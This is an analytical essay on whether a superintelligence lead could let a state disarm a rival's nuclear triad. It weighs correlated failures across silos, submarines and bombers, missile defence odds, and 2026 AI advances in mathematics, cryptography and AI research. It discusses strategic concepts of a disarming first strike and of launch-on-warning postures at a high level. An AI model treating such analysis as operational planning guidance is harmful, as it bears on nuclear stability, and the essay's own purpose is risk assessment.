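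Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives a more recent example of the method. He asks whether the threat of Chinese sabotage would stop the United States from building a superintelligence alone. He estimates a 70% chance that China would expect such a system to disempower it, a 60% chance that China would then sabotage the project, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplied together, these give about 25%. Delaney calls the premises "largely independent", but the calculation doesn't require independence, since each figure assumes that the earlier premises hold.

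Other routes to the same outcome raise the odds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) suggest in *Against racing to AGI* that autonomous weapons might knock out command posts or the nuclear weapons themselves. They also suggest that AI-based intelligence might find the weapons. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries that powerful AI could find ways to detect and strike submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches.

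Most of these are not complete routes. Blinding a rival's satellites might keep its silo missiles on the ground, but it would not sink its submarines. Having several complete routes also helps an attacker less if they share a common cause. If two routes each have a 10% chance of working and are independent, there is a 19% chance that at least one works. If both depend on the same AI breakthrough and always work or fail together, the chance is only 10%. So a forecaster who believes that AI progress is highly correlated should raise the odds that an attacker meets every requirement, but give less weight to the number of alternatives.

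### Everything at once, without a rehearsal

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani set out the main case against a single decisive capability in a 2025 article for Foreign Affairs and then on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They accept that AI may make submarines and launchers easier to track. But for a strike to work, the attacker's information about every leg must be right at the same moment, and so must its forecast of how the rival's command network will behave. A general lead in AI could improve all of that information, but it would not let the attacker test the plan beforehand.

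The need to strike everything at once is less of an obstacle if the attacker can wait. Suppose it can locate all the hidden weapons on one day in five, independently from day to day. Within ten days it has an 89% chance of at least one such day, and it could keep its forces ready until then. An attack on the command network could also reduce the need for simultaneous strikes. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, suggests that such an attack could realistically suppress decisions for minutes or hours, giving the attacker time to find and destroy the weapons it had missed. Winter-Levy thinks a cyber attack might give the attacker time in the same way.

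But waiting for a complete picture helps only if the attacker can tell it from one that merely looks complete, which is hard without realistic tests. A navy can test its sensors on its own submarines, and a missile force can test interceptors against its own decoys, but neither test shows how the rival's submarines and decoys will behave. The attacker also cannot safely test malware on the rival's real command network. It would have to build a model, which could be only as good as its knowledge of some of the world's most secret systems. A superhuman AI could presumably run far better simulations than people can, but if it used the same mistaken assumptions about the rival for every leg, its errors would also be correlated across the legs.

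Winter-Levy and Lalwani are less confident about a very fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. In their account, if AI progress turns into military advantage faster than rivals adapt, there is a period in which an attacker might succeed. They still expect physical limits to hold, and they expect governments to need time to test new systems and change their plans even if the technology appears overnight. But Lalwani said that a fast takeoff "could really change the calculus".

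Some advances would also be much easier to hide than others. A rival might never notice that American software had become far better at reading data the United States already collected, but it would notice sensors spreading across the oceans or a huge new missile defence. This makes the two kinds of advance hard to combine. An attacker with a secret breakthrough in intelligence but no missile defence has to destroy nearly all of the rival's weapons. Building the defence would let it tolerate some surviving weapons, but would also alert the rival, which could then move or hide the weapons that the breakthrough had exposed. Pimpale suggests that an attacker might disguise military satellites as a commercial constellation, but admits that espionage could expose the plan.

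Other writers expect even a superintelligence to fall short of a complete disarming strike. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the political scientist James Fearon's view that a superintelligence would struggle to overcome a rival's countermeasures. Fearon contributed an essay on the subject to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Delaney thinks that an early superintelligence might leave dozens of warheads usable. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, disagrees. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as saying that the military advantage of superintelligence "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents".

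### Weapons with little to hack

In Aschenbrenner's scenario, superintelligent AI finds a rival's weapons with new sensors and disables them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, think he could be right but doubt that it would be easy, because nuclear weapons are simple machines. The first ones contained no computing equipment. Missiles use microprocessors for guidance, but they can work with technology familiar to engineers of the 1950s. The weapons are not connected to any network, so an attacker cannot hack them directly.

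If Goldstein and Salib are right, the weapons themselves contain little software for an advanced AI to attack, so its most general power, skill with software, would be of little use against them. The AI would have to reach them physically, which is a different task for a silo, a submarine and a bomber. The exception they raise is the system that transmits launch orders, which uses software and serves every leg. Their argument holds only if enough weapons could still receive an order, or fire without one, after a very sophisticated attack on that system.

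They are careful not to press this too far. They write that the most common mistake in discussions of AI is to underrate how much it could change, and the second most common is to assume an almost godlike AI that can do anything. The simplicity of some weapons is a better argument against the second mistake than for the first, because a submarine can be sunk even if its missiles are impossible to hack.

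### Missile defence as a final layer

An attacker that can shoot down missiles no longer has to destroy every weapon on the ground or at sea. Pimpale thinks a disarming attack is viable only because of this, since even a well-executed strike would probably miss something. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives low odds to a strike on the weapons alone, partly because a rival can cheaply add decoys and camouflage. It considers a strike combined with missile defence plausible, because the defence would only have to "mop up" the missiles that survived.

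Suppose a strike leaves no warheads 20% of the time, five warheads 50% of the time, and a fully loaded American submarine with about 90 warheads the other 30%. Without a missile defence, an attacker that cannot accept any retaliation succeeds 20% of the time. If it can intercept each warhead with an independent probability of 0.9, it stops all five 59% of the time but has almost no chance of stopping all 90. This raises its overall chance of success to about 50% by turning many near misses into successes, although the strike on the three legs is no better than before.

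The benefit falls quickly as the number of survivors grows.

| Warheads that survive the strike | None gets through at 90% interception | None gets through at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 12, the average for a Chinese missile submarine | 28% | 89% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% |
| 90, the average for an American one | 0.008% | 40% |

With 20 surviving warheads and 90% interception, two get through on average. An attacker prepared to lose two cities would find the outcome acceptable about 68% of the time, compared with 12% for one that could bear no losses. Winter-Levy said on 80,000 Hours that nuclear experts disagree about how much this kind of difference matters. Most academics think that destroying 90% of a large arsenal changes little, because the remaining 10% would still be devastating. American policy has long treated the difference between losing two cities and losing 20 as very important.

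The figures in the table assume that interceptions succeed or fail independently. But a decoy that fools one interceptor will often fool others of the same kind, because they use the same sensors and software. If there is a 10% chance that the rival's decoys fool every interceptor and all 20 warheads get through, the average number arriving rises from two to 3.8. More importantly, the chance of stopping every warhead can't exceed 90%, however good the interceptors are otherwise. Adding a second layer doesn't help either if the same decoys fool both.

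AI could help missile defences tell warheads from decoys, but it would have to learn from examples, and Winter-Levy pointed out that rivals can manipulate their own missile tests to mislead it. The attacker's defence might then pass every trial but fail completely against a real retaliatory strike.

Hitting a missile while it is still climbing avoids the problem of decoys, because it has not yet released them. But interceptors in orbit are always moving, so most are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18, and many times more to destroy a missile that climbs faster. At that rate, the constellation of about 100,000 interceptors that Pimpale has in mind could handle about 60 Hwasong-18s launched together from one area. That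 might be enough after a very successful first strike, but not against an intact Russian or Chinese force.

Existing defences fall far short of this. Pimpale counts 44 American interceptors and gives each a 55% chance of success. If their failures were independent, firing four at a lone warhead would stop it about 96% of the time. Against 20 warheads, only two would be available for each, and the chance of stopping them all would be about 1%. Winter-Levy cited a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might block North Korea's arsenal but not Russia's. Pimpale's constellation would cost $1 trillion at $10 million per interceptor, or $100 billion at a tenth of that price, excluding launch costs.

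A ballistic missile defence also affects the legs unequally. Warheads from silos, mobile launchers and submarines all have to get past it, so a single decoy design that worked against it would let warheads from all three through. Bombers avoid it altogether, as do weapons such as Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. An attacker would need other defences against these, and success in intercepting warheads in space would be weak evidence that those defences worked.

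### How the defender could separate the legs again

Amodei argues that countermeasures will work only for a state with comparably powerful AI, because a weaker side would lose every contest of quality and quantity. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think that many of the best countermeasures, such as netting over roads, need little technology. Amodei is more convincing about contests between similar systems, such as drones against drones or hackers against automated defences. But a net over a parked truck only has to deny the satellite a usable signal, although a much more capable AI might infer the truck's location from other evidence, such as radio traffic or the crew's habits.

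A defender would still benefit from having its own AI, but how much depends on the length of the attacker's lead. Pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months and the time needed for an American breakout at two to five years. If the lead stayed at seven months, China would reach the same level of AI 17 to 53 months before the breakout was complete, and could use that time to find its own weak points and design countermeasures. The scenario therefore depends on the lead growing, which Pimpale expects because stronger AI speeds up the development of its successors. China might also fall behind for lack of computing power, even with equally good models. But Rendall and colleagues note an argument that espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

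*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that an American lead would probably not undermine China's deterrent, because China could use its own AI industry to keep strengthening its forces. Russia has many more warheads but almost no ability to compete in AI, so its arsenal would give it time that it could not use well. The paper therefore ranks China's deterrent as more secure than Russia's, the reverse of the usual ranking by arsenal size. This makes sense if the AI lead itself is the common cause of failure across the legs, because China and Russia differ far more in how far they trail the United States in AI than in the quality of their submarines or silos.

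A defender's prospects depend partly on whether its countermeasures would work or fail for the same reason. In a hypothetical case, an attacker with a large AI lead has an independent 90% chance of defeating each of three legs, and so a 73% chance of defeating all three. The defender has a countermeasure for each leg, with a 40% chance of saving that leg.

- If all three countermeasures come from one defensive AI system, and work or fail together, the attacker still beats every leg 44% of the time.
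- If they are unrelated, say netting for the launchers, an escort for the submarines and more airfields for the bombers, the attacker beats every leg only 16% of the time.

The defender needs only one leg to survive, so three independent chances of survival are worth much more than one chance shared by all three legs. The defender's own AI would best keep those chances independent by producing several different countermeasures that still work even if the AI proves inferior to the attacker's.

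Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, apply similar reasoning to the weapons in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*. They point out that the present force changes slowly. The first Columbia-class submarine will take from 2020 to 2031 to build, and even modest warhead changes typically take a decade. A rival that could break out in two to five years would do so before such changes were complete. The researchers also doubt that any credible modification would protect existing systems against weaknesses that AI might find. They consider it safer to prepare a wide variety of ways to retaliate, including options that the United States developed but never deployed and that "do not suffer the same defeat mechanisms".

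The value of a weapon added to back up the triad depends more on what would make it fail than on how often it would fail. If a breakthrough has a 10% chance of defeating the whole triad, adding a weapon that the same breakthrough would also defeat nine times in ten lowers the chance of being disarmed only to 9%. Adding a much less reliable weapon, one that fails half the time for unrelated reasons, lowers it to 5%.

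Variety protects better against a particular discovery, such as a new way to detect submarines, than against a general ability to make discoveries. An AI that found the weakness in the triad could go on to look for weaknesses in the new weapons. The attacker would still need time to find, test and exploit each one, and Generous and colleagues expect the defender's AI to keep suggesting new options meanwhile. They acknowledge that this could start a destabilising arms race.

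A defender that cannot keep up might try to slow the rival's AI through the kind of sabotage Delaney considers, which would lower the rival's odds of success against every leg at once. Pimpale thinks this would work only early on, before the leading state had trained AI good enough to design the weapons. Pruet and colleagues say the weaker side loses more by attacking than by waiting if AI's benefits come gradually, but an early attack looks better if they come abruptly and promise a decisive advantage.

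Some responses are dangerous in themselves. Goldstein and Salib expect a threatened state to consider giving more people authority to launch, or automatic systems that fire unless someone regularly stops them. It might even threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory, which no missile defence could block, and risk a nuclear winter. These measures would make retaliation harder to prevent but substantially raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis.

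## What AI achieved across unrelated fields in 2026

The argument that a lead in AI could defeat every leg assumes that one general capability will produce breakthroughs in many fields at about the same time. In 2026 this happened in mathematics, theoretical computer science and cryptography. Evidence from laboratories and tests of visual perception supports the assumption less well, and a disarming strike would need much physical work as well as new ideas.

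### Long-open problems solved within weeks

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*, the model was general-purpose, not trained specifically for mathematics.

On 1 September OpenAI set a newer internal model to work on the remaining Millennium Prize problems, which are famous unsolved questions in mathematics. About a week later it had a solution to the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Roughly 10,000 AI agents worked on it at a cost of millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

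The next results came even closer together. On 18 October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) gives the proof in ordinary mathematics and in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI published the paper on 26 October and released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis the same day. That hypothesis held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve, and many other results about hard problems relied on it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's models had found the core of a faster method on 16 October, with no human input.

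On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, on the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every well-behaved linear transformation of a standard infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space into itself. Claude constructed one that does not, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras describes in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026).

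AI agents also helped set records for factoring RSA numbers, each of which is the product of two large primes. A widely used form of encryption depends on those primes being hard to recover. The public record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of the company Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 on 19 September. Their agents adapted existing software to run on idle graphics chips, so this was more an engineering success than a mathematical discovery.

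These results are good evidence of a common cause. If a forecaster at the start of 2026 had given local smoothing, the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the invariant subspace problem each an independent 2% chance of being solved that year, the chance of all three being solved would have been one in 125,000. That figure exaggerates the surprise, because the three problems were chosen after they were solved. A forecaster with a list of 150 such problems would have expected three solutions, but would not have expected two companies' models to produce all three within seven weeks. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* adds results in group theory, coding theory and quantum complexity, among other fields.

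The two companies also reached the same result on 3-SAT at almost the same time. If one general capability makes many discoveries possible, a rival with similar models can make them too. An AI lead then helps against every leg only while the rival's models are worse.

### Why cheap checking matters

In all these fields, checking an answer is far easier than finding it. Anyone can check a factorisation by multiplying the two factors, and a computer can check a proof written in Lean. The mathematician Terence Tao and OpenAI's Mark Chen discussed AI in March 2026. According to OpenAI's summary, they thought it could help most under conditions that included strong verification.

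Trying a problem many times is worthwhile when answers are easy to check. Suppose each attempt has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of producing a correct proof. Ten thousand attempts will produce about ten correct proofs, and a computer can pick them out. If an expert had to spend a day reading each attempt, finding the first correct one would take 1,000 days on average. An attacker with 10,000 possible maps of a rival's submarine patrols would be worse off than the expert, because checking even one map means searching the sea.

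Some results within these fields are harder to check than others. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an improved attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages, and a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that anyone can confirm the HAWK attack by running the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. The AES result is a subtler speed-up. A proof in Lean would help verify it, but experts would still have to confirm that the theorem means what its authors intended.

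A proof can also be checked without explaining the result. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that the Lean proof of one OpenAI result gave no understanding of why it is true. Mathematicians can still rely on such a theorem because software has checked the proof, but a president who had to rely on a war plan that nobody understood would have no such check.

Two explanations fit the mathematical results equally well. The models may be getting better at technical work of every kind, or mainly at work whose answers are easy to check. More theorems would not help a forecaster choose between these explanations, because both lead us to expect more theorems. Only results in fields where answers are hard to check can help distinguish them. Suppose a major advance in such a field has a 50% chance under the first explanation and a 10% chance under the second. For a forecaster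 who starts out undecided, seeing one would raise the probability of the first explanation from 50% to 83%, and not seeing one would lower it to 36%.

### Laboratories, images and hurricanes

Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers concluded that when AI speeds up some stages of research, later stages such as testing and checking become the bottleneck.

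*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of physical laboratory work by 153 novices, some with help from AI models and some without. The models made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of tasks. But the trial used models from mid-2025, well before the ones that produced the autumn's proofs, and it measured how well beginners carry out known procedures. It therefore provides little evidence about what an expert team could do with the models of late 2026.

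*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text.

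The drop to 86% is partly good news for anyone who wants to use such models to search images. If the models always failed on the same few questions, the stricter score would have stayed near 97%. Many of the errors evidently vary between versions of a question, so asking several times and comparing the answers would catch some of them, though not those the model makes every time. An attacker would presumably also use specialised software for satellite images, which this test did not cover. The scores also understate how well the models do on ordinary images, because the researchers chose questions that some model had already failed.

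Google DeepMind's hurricane model shows that AI can make rapid progress on a physical problem. The model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Michael Lowry reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that in the 2026 season up to 6 September, the model predicted storms' paths five days ahead up to 30% better than the official American forecasts.

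This is an important counterexample, but the system is specialised, so it does not show that one general model's skill carries over from mathematics to the weather. Forecasting also shares some advantages with mathematics, because the model can learn from decades of records and forecasters can check each forecast against the actual storm within days. A navy looking for foreign missile submarines has few recordings to learn from and may never find out whether its guesses were right. Finding mobile launchers is closer to weather forecasting, because satellites collect plenty of images, but the attacker still has few confirmed examples of hidden launchers.

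### What remains after design becomes instant

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the total time saved when only part of a job becomes faster. If a fraction p of the work speeds up by a factor s, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If design takes 60% of a ten-year weapons programme and AI makes the design work instant, four years of building and testing remain, so the programme is only 2.5 times as fast. The table shows how long the programme would take if AI sped up design by smaller amounts.

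| Speed of design | Building and testing unchanged | Building and testing twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 years | 8 years |
| Twice as fast | 7 years | 5 years |
| Ten times as fast | 4.6 years | 2.6 years |
| Instant | 4 years | 2 years |

Once design is ten times as fast, making it instant saves only another seven months, while doubling the speed of building and testing saves two years. Even with instant design, the tenfold overall speed-up that Pruet and colleagues imagine in undersea sensing would require building and testing to go four times as fast.

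The law also affects whether the legs become vulnerable together. Suppose an attacker needs three programmes that each take six years to design, then three, four and seven years respectively to build and test. Without AI, they finish after nine, ten and thirteen years. With instant design, each finishes six years sooner, after three, four and seven years, but the first and last are still four years apart. A rival that notices the first can use those four years to protect the weapons that the last is meant to threaten, although its countermeasures, including the varied retaliatory weapons proposed at Los Alamos, also need building and testing.

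Amdahl's law assumes a fixed division of work, which may be too pessimistic. Better simulations might replace some physical tests, and better designs might be easier to build.

There is evidence that AI is already speeding up AI development. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026) reports a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the main measure. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI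 R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so AI development looks more like mathematics than a sea trial. METR's finding is a reason to expect faster design, and so to move down the rows of the table, but it is weaker evidence for moving to the right-hand column. Still, Lorica writes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, and much better models might eventually speed up factories and tests too.

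### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A weakness in a widely used encryption method exposes every system that relies on it, so code-breaking is the clearest case of one discovery that could affect many targets. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other government bodies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, but that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat".

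In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and that the American post-quantum standards were unaffected. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

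The NSA's requests are known only from unnamed sources. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times account that the NSA asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. A Reuters story published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), reports that Google also paused and that the NSA is considering security clearances for researchers and a right to see significant findings first. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether every company paused, and the joint statement does not mention a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to make such decisions.

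Any link to nuclear command is conjecture. On the day of the NSA's notice, a former Homeland Security official wrote that encryption protects everything from bank accounts to "our nuclear secrets" (quoted in Raw Story's *NSA 'red alert' sets off mass freakout over 'nuclear secrets' threat*, 2026). But neither the official nor the companies nor the NSA has said publicly that the weaknesses affect the network that carries launch orders. The NSA did write that national security systems depend on cryptography (quoted in Tsai, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, 2026), but so does almost all modern technology. According to Matishak and Martin, none of the methods that the NSA told operators to remove is approved for national security systems. That is mildly reassuring, but the guidance does not identify those methods as the ones with the newly found weaknesses.

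Breaking encryption would also be only one part of an attack on the command network. Reading a message does not stop it from arriving, and the older parts of the American network give outsiders few ways in. Reading messages would probably help more with finding weapons, as it did against Soviet submarines and mobile missiles. The NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to decrypt later. Those messages would not show where a submarine is at the time they are decrypted, but they might reveal how its fleet usually operates.

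Amdahl's law applies to the defender here, because finding a weakness faster does not speed up replacing vulnerable equipment, some of which could stay exposed for years. Claude Mythos Preview took about 60 hours to find its attack on HAWK, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. A presidential order of June 2026 gives US agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum methods, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by mid-2027.

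Pausing research might not keep that discovery from a rival. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work that Americans could not. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months and that, by some estimates, Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese laboratories kept working and both figures are right, the pause would have cut the American lead in this field by almost two-thirds.

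### Fast and slow steps in a disarming strike

An attacker could easily check its answers for some steps in a disarming strike, as a mathematician can check a proof. Checking the others requires physical trials or a rival's cooperation, which no attacker can expect.

| Step | How the attacker could check its work | Likely pace with better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking codes | The message becomes readable | Fast |
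| Designing missiles, sensors and software | Simulations, then trials | Fast until the trials |
| Finding flaws in the command network's software | Tests on a copy, if it has one | Fast on the copy, uncertain on the real network |
| Picking launchers out of satellite images | A few confirmed examples | Fairly fast, with errors that are hard to notice |
| Collecting signals from submarines | Trials at sea, mostly on its own boats | Slow |
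| Building satellites, drones and interceptors | Production and launch | Slow |
| Striking every leg at once | The strike itself | No comparable result in 2026 |

Programmes against different legs can share most of the fast steps, since the same models can break codes, write software and design equipment for all of them. The slow steps are usually specific to one leg. The record of 2026 therefore supports a strong correlation across legs in how quickly an attacker could design the means to defeat them, but a much weaker one in when those means would be ready.

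The most impressive results of 2026 came from methods that allowed for many failures. When one of OpenAI's 10,000 agents followed a wrong idea, the company lost some computing time. But an attacker would have only one attempt in a disarming strike, and any submarines it missed could still fire.
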